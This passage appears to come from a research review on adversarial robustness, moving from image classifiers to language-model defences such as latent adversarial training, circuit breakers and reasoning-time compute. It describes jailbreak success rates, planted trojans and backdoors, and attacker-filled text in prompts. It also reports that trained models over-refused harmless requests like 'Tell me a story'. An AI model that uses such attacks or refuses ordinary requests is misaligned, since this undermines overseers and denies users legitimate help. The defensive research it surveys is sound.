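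The method makes a single denoising pass because running all of the diffusion model's steps for every noisy copy would take too long (*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, 2025). The 2022 paper reported higher certified accuracy than any earlier defence for ℓ2 radii up to 2 on ImageNet and up to 0.5 on CIFAR-10. *DiffSmooth* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) added a second round of smoothing after the denoiser and raised the best certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 1.5 from 36.0% to 53.0%.

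*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) still builds its classifiers on diffusion denoisers and credits the denoisers with state-of-the-art results. But according to *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025), smoothing can still certify robustness only against small attacks, and doing so lowers accuracy on unaltered images.

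## Would more scale close the remaining gap?

Much of the progress in adversarial training has come from larger networks and more generated images. The leading network on RobustBench came from a project to calculate how much using more of both would help, and that network still misclassifies 26% of CIFAR-10 test images under attack.

### A scaling law for adversarial training

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained eight WideResNets, with 6 million to 316 million parameters, on up to 100 million generated images each. The images came from seven generators, whose quality they measured by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is 0 when they match. FID ranged from 35.54 for the worst generator to 1.65 for the best. They trained all the networks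 with TRADES and ten steps of PGD per image, which takes about nine times as much computation as ordinary training.

From these runs they fitted a formula for the loss of a network with N parameters and D training images:

loss = 6.69/N^0.24 + 9.89(1 + FID)^−0.28/D^0.23 + 0.48(1 + FID)^0.16.

The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. The last depends only on the quality of the images, so scale does not reduce it. Bartoldson and colleagues then converted loss to accuracy with a straight line fitted to their networks, accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × loss.

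For a network with 366 million parameters trained on 500 million images with an FID of 1.65, the formula predicts a loss of 0.059 + 0.075 + 0.561 = 0.695, which corresponds to an accuracy of 73.6%. The constant term, 0.561, makes up about four-fifths of that loss. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network of this size on a mix of real images and 300 million different generated ones, repeating some of the generated images. It reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack and became the RobustBench leader. This match is closer than expected, because the formula predicts accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack, which is usually about a point higher than accuracy under AutoAttack.

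The formula also showed that earlier networks were too large for the number of images they trained on. A network with 79 million parameters, trained on more images, scored 71.59%, while Wang and colleagues' 267-million-parameter network scored 70.69% with the same amount of training computation.

Using the published values, and dividing the computation between parameters and images in the best way, the formula gives these accuracies:

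| Training computation (operations) | Best generator tested (FID 1.65) | Perfect generator (FID 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 73% | 78% |
| 10^24 | 79% | 84% |
| 10^27 | 82% | 87% |
| 10^30 | 83% | 89% |
| Unlimited | 84% | 90% |

Bartoldson and colleagues put human accuracy at about 90% and estimated that a network would need roughly 10^30 operations to approach it, even with unlimited perfect data. That is about 700 million times the computation used for the leading network, and it would take 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time. The formula implies that the network would have about 3 trillion parameters and train on 45 trillion images.

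The slow rate of improvement is better established than the plateau. The formula accurately predicted the losses for two generators left out of the fit. But no generator had an FID below 1.65, so the predicted rise from 84% to 90% is extrapolation. The line that converts loss to accuracy comes from networks that were at most about 71% accurate. It would give an accuracy of 126% at zero loss, so the relationship can't stay linear all the way to zero loss. Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted a second formula with a constant term of 0.52 instead of 0.48, which lowers the plateau to 87%.

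The law also describes only WideResNets trained in one way. A better architecture or training objective would have a different curve, and the vision transformer ViT-L/2 has already reached 74.97%. Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that progress depends more on better algorithms and architectures than on scale.

### Images that people also get wrong

A plateau below 100% would make sense if some attacks change an image so much that its original label no longer fits. Bartoldson and colleagues looked for such cases among the 2,629 test images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three members of the team classified the attacked versions without a time limit, then the clean ones. GPT-4 also classified the attacked versions.

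On average, the three people correctly classified about 64% of the attacked images, while GPT-4 correctly classified about 44%. To estimate human accuracy on the whole test set, Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would correctly classify all 7,371 images on which the attack had failed. This gives an accuracy of 90.46%, close to the predicted plateau. They attribute the remaining 10% or so to attacks that change an image so that its original label no longer fits.

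That share is probably too high. The people were about 25% less accurate on the attacked images than on the clean ones, so they must have misclassified more than a tenth of the clean ones. Many of these images were hard to classify even without the attack, and the network gets 632 of the clean ones wrong. The attack accounts for only about 6 of the 9.5 points of human error.

A direct count of invalid images is also lower. Bartoldson and colleagues called an image valid if at least two of the four participants, or one who was confident, gave the original label. This rule made 727 images invalid, or 7.3% of the test set. In 39% of those, the network and most of the participants chose the same wrong class. These 280 or so images, about 3% of the test set, are the best evidence that an attack within the standard budget can turn a picture of one thing into a picture of another.

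Three colleagues from one laboratory are a small sample, and nobody checked the assumption about the other 7,371 images. The attack was also designed to fool the network, and people might do worse against one designed to fool them. The study shows that some attacked images no longer match their labels, but it cannot establish that the limit is 90%, and its agreement with the scaling law may be a coincidence.

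People had seemed much harder to fool in earlier work. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) found that perturbations computed on ordinary networks increased human errors when people saw the images only briefly. The difference may come from the network used to compute the perturbations. Bartoldson and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo in which perturbations computed on robust networks fooled people more easily. A robust network is insensitive to many of the faint patterns that people cannot see, so an attack has to change something visible.

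Invalid labels explain little of the current gap between the leading network and people. Removing the 727 images with invalid labels raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.49%, but it also raises the estimate for people to 96.46%, so the gap stays at about 17 points.

### Perceptual manifolds

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) looked for the cause of that difference in the images that a network assigns to a class. They define a network's perceptual manifold for "cat" as the set of all possible images that the network gives a probability above 0.9 of being a cat. For an ordinary network, most of these images look like noise.

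To sample the set, they start from random noise and follow the gradient that raises the probability of "cat" until it passes 0.9. They repeat this up to a million times and measure how widely the results spread, using the participation ratio

(λ₁ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_D²),

where the λs are the variances along the D principal directions of the sample. If three directions have variances of 1, 1 and 1, the ratio is 3. If the variances are 4, 1 and 1, it is 36/18 = 2, and if only one direction varies, it is 1.

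CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 dimensions. Photographs of a single class have a participation ratio of about 10. The perceptual manifolds of an ordinarily trained WideResNet have a ratio of about 3,060, and those of the most robust networks have a ratio of about 250. On ImageNet, where images have 150,528 dimensions, the ratios are about 20 for photographs and more than 130,000 for an ordinary ResNet-50.

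Salvatore and colleagues argue that a set extending in nearly every direction passes close to every image, so a small change to any picture can reach it. They illustrate this with a d-dimensional ellipsoid, centred at a random point in the cube of possible images. The expected squared distance from another random point to the ellipsoid is approximately

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the ellipsoid's effective radius. The difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1 has a variance of 1/6, so each direction in which the ellipsoid does not extend adds 1/6 to the squared distance. With D = 3,072, those directions contribute 510 at d = 10, 470 at d = 250 and only 2 at d = 3,060. In their simulation, which includes the effect of the radius, the squared distance falls from about 500 to about 50.

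Even a squared ℓ2 distance of 50 is too far for an attacker, since the standard ℓ∞ budget allows at most about 3. The toy model shows that the distance falls as dimension rises, but it does not show that dimension alone makes ordinary networks as fragile as they are.

Among 18 networks from RobustBench, those with higher robust accuracy tended to have lower-dimensional manifolds, and lower-dimensional manifolds tended to be further from random noise. Robust ImageNet networks showed the same pattern. For a few classes in the most robust networks, the samples looked like horses, dogs or deer. Salvatore and colleagues conclude that robustness requires manifolds with about as few dimensions as those of human concepts.

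The correlation is clear, but there are several reasons to doubt that dimension is the cause:

- The two measurements are not independent. A million images of pure noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063. If a network needs only a tiny change to call noise a cat, the samples remain nearly pure noise, and the ratio is high for that reason alone.
- The threshold of 0.9 treats networks differently. Robust networks typically give correctly classified test images a probability of only 60% to 70%, so their manifolds leave out many of the photographs they recognise. Some of the reduction in dimension may reflect lower confidence.
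- Adversarial training could produce both robustness and compact manifolds without either causing the other.
- A network can be fairly robust without compact manifolds. One with 43.21% robust accuracy had participation ratios between 1,397 and 3,016.

Researchers could test the claim directly by training a network to shrink its manifolds without showing it attacked images, and then attacking it. Salvatore and colleagues suggest that training could lower the dimension, but they did not try it. For now, the participation ratio is a useful sign of how far robust networks remain from natural images. By this measure, their dimension is about 25 times that of natural images.

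### Scale without adversarial training

Scale might also help without adversarial training, which would avoid most of the expense. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 existing vision models with 20 million to 2.9 billion parameters, trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. It measured the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified images that a model gets wrong after they are altered. On average, the rate was 3.2 percentage points lower with ten times as much training data and 13.4 points lower with a model ten times as large.

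These two figures overlap because the larger models had usually trained on more data. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both factors together, the effect of ten times more data dropped to 0.46 points, while the effect of model size remained at 12.5. The quality of the data may matter more than the amount. The largest version of DINOv2, trained on 142 million carefully selected images, had the lowest rate, 10.3%. Two models trained on about 155 times as many images came close but did not beat it. But the models also differ in architecture and training method, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the data.

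The alterations included colour shifts, overlaid geometric patterns, blur and other corruptions, and artistic renderings of the same objects. Unlike the attacks behind the 73.71% figure, they had no fixed perturbation budget and did not use the model's gradients. Zimmerli and colleagues note that their trends may not hold for gradient-based attacks. An ordinary network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 under such attacks is 0%, so resistance to visible alterations is weak evidence of resistance to a small, optimised change.

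One of their experiments shows that robustness can be narrow even when the changes are visible. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on images covered with geometric patterns, and it became robust to new shapes, sizes and rotations of the pattern, but not to new colours.

### The cost in clean accuracy

Robust networks also tend to be less accurate on unaltered images. If a shortage of data causes this loss of accuracy, more scale should remove it, but some of the loss might be unavoidable.

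In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a problem in which the two conflict. The label is +1 or −1. One input equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. The other d inputs are weak, each averaging η times the label, with random noise of standard deviation 1.

With d = 10,000 weak inputs and η = 0.03, a single weak input is almost useless, but the average of all of them has the correct sign 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change each input by 0.06 can move that average from 0.03 to −0.03, and a classifier that relies on it is then almost always wrong. A classifier that uses only the strong input is right 95% of the time, with or without the attack.

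No classifier can combine the advantages of both. After the attack, an example with label +1 and a correct strong input looks exactly like an unaltered example with label −1 and a misleading strong input, so a classifier has to give both the same answer. If its clean error is δ, it can be wrong on at most a fraction δ/0.05 of the misleading examples, so it can be right on at most the same fraction of the attacked examples that look like them. Its robust accuracy is therefore at most 0.95 × δ/0.05 = 19δ. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%.

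More data does not help here, because the limit comes from the distribution. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves a similar result for another artificial problem, where adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by a fixed amount even with infinite data, except in a special case.

Yang and colleagues replied that classes of photographs are far enough apart for a classifier to be both accurate and robust in principle. The artificial problem differs because its two classes overlap and the attacker can move each weak input by the full distance between the class averages.

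They attributed the lower clean accuracy to poor generalisation. On CIFAR-10, their adversarially trained network correctly classified 99.84% of unaltered training images but only 83.51% of unaltered test images, a gap of 16 points compared with 6 for an ordinary network. Dropout, which switches off random units during training to reduce overfitting, improved accuracy on both unaltered and attacked images in SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs. With TRADES, dropout raised clean accuracy from 91.85% to 94.10% and accuracy under PGD attack from 54.37% to 62.41%. The ordinary network with dropout still had a higher clean accuracy, at 96.66%.

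The two arguments are partly compatible. A network must still learn a robust classifier from limited data, and giving up the non-robust features in photographs leaves it less to learn from. The human study also weakens the reply a little, because if an attack can turn a horse into a convincing dog, the two classes come closer together than any horse and dog photographs in the dataset.

Results on CIFAR-10 suggest that limited data causes most of the loss in clean accuracy. The leading network is larger than the original TRADES network and was trained on far more images. Its clean accuracy is about 9 points higher, within about 2 points of many ordinary WideResNets. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy on MNIST when there were few training images and reduced it as the number grew, which seems to conflict with this explanation. But their largest training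 sets were the standard ones, thousands of times smaller than 300 million images.

*VanillaBench*, published in July 2026, measured the cost for 186 robust networks on RobustBench by comparing their clean accuracy with published figures for ordinary networks. The table shows how many percentage points the robust networks are behind on average:

| Dataset and budget | Behind the same or a similar architecture | Behind exactly the same architecture | Ten most robust networks, behind the best ordinary network |
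|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 5.7 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 7.6 | 7.9 | 5.9 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 13.1 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 17.5 | 14.0 | 21.2 |

The accuracy gap between robust and ordinary networks has narrowed. In 2019, the average robust ImageNet network was 25 points less accurate than the best ordinary network at the time, and in 2024 the difference was under 14. The gap remains largest on CIFAR-100, which has the same number of training images as CIFAR-10 but only a tenth as many per class.

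These averages mix old and new methods, and 94 of the comparisons use a related architecture because nobody had published a figure for the exact one. The matched figures may also understate how much accuracy recent networks lose when trained for robustness, because many of these networks trained on millions of additional images, while most of the ordinary CIFAR networks they are matched with trained on the standard 50,000. It would be fairer to train the same architecture both ways on the same images.

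## Do these methods carry over to language models?

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. An attacker chooses words instead of colour values, and usually wants the model to do something its developer trained it to refuse, such as explaining how to commit a crime. The min-max objective of adversarial training assumes a set of permitted changes, a gradient for searching that set, and a correct label, none of which has an obvious equivalent in text.

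### Tokens and unwanted behaviour

Tokens are discrete, so an attacker cannot change a word by 3% of its range, and PGD cannot take small steps from one token to another. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, an attacker who adds ten tokens to a prompt has about 10^47 choices. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) report that R2D2, an earlier method that trains against added tokens, needed 2,565 forward passes and 5 backward passes through the model for a single adversarial example.

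A norm also cannot define which prompts are equivalent, because adding the word "not" can reverse a request, while a complete rewording can leave its meaning unchanged. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) point out that a safety policy can determine whether a particular change matters, but that nobody can efficiently search all possible changes in advance. Developers therefore train models against known attacks, and attackers look for new ones.

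The usual measure of failure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model fulfils under attack. Another model usually judges whether an answer breaks a policy, and even people often disagree about that. Like robust accuracy, the rate depends on which attacks the testers tried.

### A perturbation between the layers

Only the input of a language model is discrete. The first layer replaces each token with a list of numbers, called its embedding, and every later layer computes with continuous values. The model can therefore be written as g ∘ f, where f turns text into hidden activations and g turns those activations into predictions. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, move the perturbation in the min-max objective from the input to the hidden activations:

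min_θ Σ max_δ loss(g(f(x) + δ), y), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

This loss has a gradient with respect to δ even when the input is text, so PGD works again. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had already tried perturbing hidden layers in 2014. Casper and colleagues expect later layers to represent concepts more abstractly, so that a small change there can trigger a failure that would otherwise require an unusual prompt. They do not assume that real attackers can change the model's hidden activations.

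However, the objective does not mean quite the same thing for language models. For images, a low loss throughout the permitted region rules out every permitted attack. A region around some hidden activations may contain states that no text can produce and leave out states that a harmful prompt does produce. Xhonneux and colleagues, for instance, let each embedding move by 5% to 10% of the average embedding's length. Two embeddings of equal length at right angles are 1.41 times that length apart, so a region of this size would rarely contain another token's embedding. Experiments are needed to show whether resistance to these perturbations protects against real prompts.

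### Training on perturbed embeddings

Xhonneux and colleagues trained on harmful requests x, each with a safe reply y and a harmful reply ŷ. For each request, ten gradient steps find the embedding perturbation δ that makes the harmful reply more likely. Their first method, CAT, then minimizes

−log p(y | x + δ) + log p(ŷ | x + δ) − log p(y_u | x_u).

The first term makes the safe reply more likely under attack, and the second makes the harmful reply less likely. The third rewards good answers to ordinary requests x_u. Without it, a model can lower the loss by refusing everything, much as small image classifiers gave every image the same label under adversarial training. The second term has no lower limit, so reducing the probability of a harmful reply from 0.01 to 0.0001 lowers the loss by another 4.6 although the behaviour hardly changes. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore add cutoffs.

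Their second method, CAPO, needs no ordinary requests. It measures how much more the trained model under attack prefers the safe reply than the original model did without an attack:

h = log[p(y | x + δ)/p₀(y | x)] − log[p(ŷ | x + δ)/p₀(ŷ | x)].

The loss is (h − 1/(2β))². With β = 0.25, it is lowest at h = 2 and penalizes any further increase, which keeps the model close to the original.

They tested five models of 2 to 7 billion parameters on 40 harmful requests, using three attacks that change the text itself. Training on embeddings made all five more robust on average. One attack succeeded on 10% of requests against a CAT-trained Zephyr model, compared with 40% against the R2D2 version, but it still succeeded often against two other CAT-trained models. With CAPO, the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3-mini resisted all three attacks on every request, although zero successes in 40 attempts is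 consistent with a true success rate of up to about 7%. Fine-tuning with the CAPO loss but without perturbations brought no gain, so the perturbations were necessary.

R2D2 needed at least 299 times as much computation for all of training. Xhonneux and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under a text attack. That is encouraging, but their p-value of 0.0075 corresponds to a sample of only four models.

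The drop in ordinary performance was easy to miss. All the CAT-trained models lost some accuracy on standard benchmarks, and R2D2 also refused many harmless requests. It refused "Tell me a story" but answered when the request was phrased as a polite question, apparently because it had learned to refuse requests with the same grammar as the harmful ones in its training. Many of these refusals disappear without the formatting that marks a conversation, and researchers usually leave that formatting out when they run multiple-choice benchmarks. On 40 harmless requests written in the style of the harmful ones, models trained with CAT or CAPO refused far fewer than R2D2 did.

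### Training on perturbed hidden activations

Casper and colleagues perturbed deeper layers to raise the loss on a desirable output, without using harmful replies. To test protection against unforeseen failures, they planted trojans (hidden triggers that cause a particular wrong output) and then fine-tuned the models on clean data.

The clearest gains were on images. A ResNet-50 trained with hidden-layer attacks had the best combinations of clean accuracy and accuracy under 18 kinds of attack it had not trained on. Ordinary adversarial training made most versions of the network more vulnerable to those attacks. For a text classifier that detects descriptions of injuries, hidden-layer training improved the area under the trade-off curve by only about 1% over embedding-space training.

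Casper and colleagues used hidden-layer and ordinary adversarial training to remove trojans from the 7-billion-parameter chat model Llama-2. Which method worked better depended on the dataset, and some settings of both entrenched the trojans. They did not test jailbreaks. They found hidden-layer training less predictable than ordinary adversarial training. Its results depend on which layer it perturbs, and nobody has a principled way to choose ε for a layer whose units have no natural scale.

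Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave the attack a specific target. It now looks for the perturbation that makes a harmful reply ỹ most likely,

min_δ loss(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ),

while training makes the safe reply more likely under that perturbation. They perturbed four layers spread evenly through the network, each with its own budget, and only at the positions of the prompt's tokens. A further penalty kept the model's answers to harmless requests close to the original ones.

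The table shows their results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model. The attack figures cover six tests, one of which uses direct harmful requests. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects.

| Training | Average attack success | Highest attack success | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 19.6% | 48.8% | 63.8% |
| Refusal training | 6.0% | 14.3% | 63.9% |
| Refusal training with embedding and hidden-layer attacks | 1.8% | 6.8% | 61.3% |

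Most of the improvement came from refusal training alone, but the perturbations removed more than two-thirds of the remaining successful attacks and lowered the MMLU score by 2.6 points. The last row combines both kinds of perturbation, so it does not show how much the hidden-layer attacks contributed. The absolute rates may be too high, because Sheshadri and colleagues estimate that the automatic judge sometimes counted mostly failed attacks as successes. They also report removing planted backdoors without knowing the trigger, which untargeted training had not done reliably.

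Work from 2026 mostly aims to reduce the data and compute these methods need. *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) reports that latent adversarial training needs more than 150,000 examples and can severely reduce a model's usefulness. It trains on abstract personality traits instead and reports comparable robustness with a thousandth of the data. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) avoids updating all the model's weights. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) keeps the embedding attacks but gives more weight to the examples where they do the most damage. It reports substantially lower attack success than CAT and CAPO with similar compute.

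### Changing the representation itself

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, did not use attacks during training. They reasoned that prompts vary endlessly, but a model has to pass through certain internal states to write a harmful answer. If training makes those states useless to the later layers, it should not matter which prompt led to them.

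Let h₀(x) be the original model's activations at chosen layers and h(x) the trained model's. With harmful text x_s and ordinary text x_r, the loss is

c_s · ReLU(cos(h₀(x_s), h(x_s))) + c_r · ‖h₀(x_r) − h(x_r)‖.

The first term turns the activations for harmful text away from their original direction. The cosine between the two directions starts at 1 and reaches 0 when they are at right angles, at which point the ReLU stops training from pushing them further apart. The second term keeps the activations for ordinary text where they were. During training, the weight c_s falls to half its initial value, and c_r rises from zero to that same value.

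Zou and colleagues tested two models on nine attacks and on plain harmful requests. They measured ordinary performance with MT-Bench, which scores conversations out of 10, and counted refusals in ordinary user conversations.

| Model | Average attack success | MT-Bench | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 76.7% | 7.60 | 2.0% |
| Mistral-7B with R2D2 | 31.7% | 6.00 | not reported |
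| Mistral-7B with rerouting | 9.8% | 7.53 | 3.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 38.1% | 8.05 | 2.2% |
| Llama-3-8B with rerouting | 3.8% | 8.00 | 6.2% |

The benchmark scores hardly changed, but refusals of ordinary requests nearly tripled on Llama-3. R2D2 was still better against the one attack it had trained on, which succeeded 7.8% of the time compared with 11.2%. The protection also depended on the training data, since models trained on one category of harm did less well on others. Some reported results fell under later, stronger tests, and Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, concluded that the method's robustness may have been overestimated.

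The method solves a different problem from the one image classifiers face, because blocking a known kind of output does not require the model to represent every input correctly. On a model that accepts images, the method reduced compliance with harmful requests by 84% under a PGD attack with a budget of 32/255, eight times the usual ImageNet budget. But Zou and colleagues state that it offers no defence against an attack that changes a class label, because no label is harmful in itself.

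### How the cost of defence grows with model size

Image scaling laws describe how robust accuracy rises with computation. For language models, the closest equivalent comes from classifiers, whose tasks have definite right answers. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) turned models with 7.6 million to about 12 billion parameters into classifiers for tasks such as detecting spam. In each round of adversarial training, they attacked 200 examples by adding tokens chosen to fool the current model, then trained it on a mixture of attacked and clean text.

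Without adversarial training, larger models were not consistently more robust. With it, larger models needed fewer examples to reduce the attack success rate to a given level, but they needed more computation because each example took more to process. Attackers had the advantage at every model size, since when the defender doubled the computation spent on training, the attacker could keep the same success rate with less than double the computation. This advantage shrank as models grew, so it could reverse if the trend continued. Larger models were also more robust than smaller ones when the attacker put the added tokens near the end of the prompt instead of at the very end, but no model reliably resisted tokens at the beginning.

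In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) reanalysed these data in October 2026, registering the method before looking at the outcomes. The study covers eight Pythia models with 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters. It measures the computation needed to bring attack success down to 10% and keep it there at the next test, without changing clean accuracy by more than 2 percentage points. The total includes the computation used to find the adversarial examples.

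On spam detection, the computation needed for defence grew as N^0.60, where N is the number of parameters, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent. The largest model has about 340 times as many parameters as the smallest, so by this formula its defence needs about 33 times as much computation. All the Pythia models trained on the same amount of text, so pretraining computation is proportional to N. Defence computation therefore fell from about 0.3% of pretraining computation for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. Across the 95% interval, the size of this fall ranges from about 4-fold to 30-fold.

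The exponents for three other tasks were also below 1:

| Task | Exponent | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Spam detection | 0.60 | 0.42 to 0.78 |
| Whether a film review is positive | 0.35 | 0.15 to 0.54 |
| Whether two passwords match | 0.40 | 0.24 to 0.55 |
| Which of two words is longer | 0.49 | 0.19 to 0.78 |

Canale counts the last result as undetermined after correcting for the number of analyses. A more serious problem is that the training recipe changed with model size. The smallest model trained for 60 rounds and the largest for 5, and the attacks grew stronger more slowly for the small models. This probably inflated the small models' costs and made the exponent too low. The four smallest models shared a recipe, but the interval for their exponent of 0.25 runs from −0.37 to 0.87, which is too wide to be conclusive.

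The spam result also rests on two training runs per model size and one family of attacks. When training used random tokens instead of optimised ones, no model reached the 10% target at any amount of compute measured. Because the test attack always took 128 steps, the result is compatible with Howe's finding that attackers who also increase their effort keep the advantage.

None of these models is a chat assistant, but in a separate pilot, Canale planted a backdoor in chat models of five sizes, from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. Safety training removed the backdoor within 256 examples when half of the training prompts contained the trigger. When none of the prompts contained it, the backdoor survived at four of the five sizes. A defence that needs few examples to fix a known failure may therefore leave an unknown one in place, even in a larger model.

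### More computation when answering

A model can also spend more computation on each answer. Zaremba and colleagues tested OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, which work through a problem before replying. In one task, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage that the attacker could fill with almost any text. As the models reasoned for longer, the attacker's success rate often fell towards zero, although the researchers had done no adversarial training for these tasks.

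This worked when the rule was unambiguous. Attackers sometimes worded harmful requests so that answering did not clearly break the policy, and then longer reasoning did not help. Reasoning can help a model apply a rule, but someone still has to write a rule that covers the case. Wu and Xiang (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found similar benefits in smaller open models when the reasoning was hidden, but longer reasoning made the models less robust when attackers could see it.

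Longer reasoning also did little against altered images. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get Rich or Die Scaling*, note that it reduced the success rate of attacks on a version of o1 only from 46% to 39%. They propose that extra computation helps only if training has already given the model the ability to follow instructions on attacked inputs.

They tested the idea on three related models that accept images and text. Each had to name a property of an object, such as its shape, while PGD altered the image to produce a wrong answer. The prompt could include a correct description of the object and an instruction to trust it over the image. Repeating the description was a crude way to spend more computation. The table gives the average number of PGD steps needed for a successful attack, without the description and with five copies of it:

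| Earlier adversarial training | Budget 16/255, none | Budget 16/255, five | Budget 64/255, none | Budget 64/255, five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.7 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 7.4 |
| Image encoder only, at 2/255 | 18.8 | 27.2 | 6.7 | 9.2 |
| Whole training process, at 8/255 | over 100 | over 100 | 25.4 | 63.2 |

At the larger budget, the description made the attack on the most robust model take two and a half times as many steps, but it hardly affected the attack on the model without adversarial training. The partly trained model benefited more at the smaller budget, which is closer to the one it had trained on. This fits the hypothesis, although an attack that needs more steps can still succeed.

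Their evidence from step-by-step reasoning is weaker. On 200 images altered to fool other models, reasoning raised accuracy by 6.5, 9.5 and 11 points for the three models, in the order of the table. McDonald and colleagues count only the last two gains as statistically significant, but the first two differ by just six images. A better test used a 20-billion-parameter reasoning model before and after adversarial fine-tuning of its image encoder. Thousands of tokens of reasoning made the model significantly more robust only after the fine-tuning.

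These experiments all used altered images, mostly with small models, so the condition may not apply to text in the same way. Zaremba's models gained robustness from longer reasoning on text without any adversarial training for the tasks. This may be because an attacker's text still consists of tokens the model saw throughout its training, whereas an optimised image perturbation is unlike anything in ordinary photographs.
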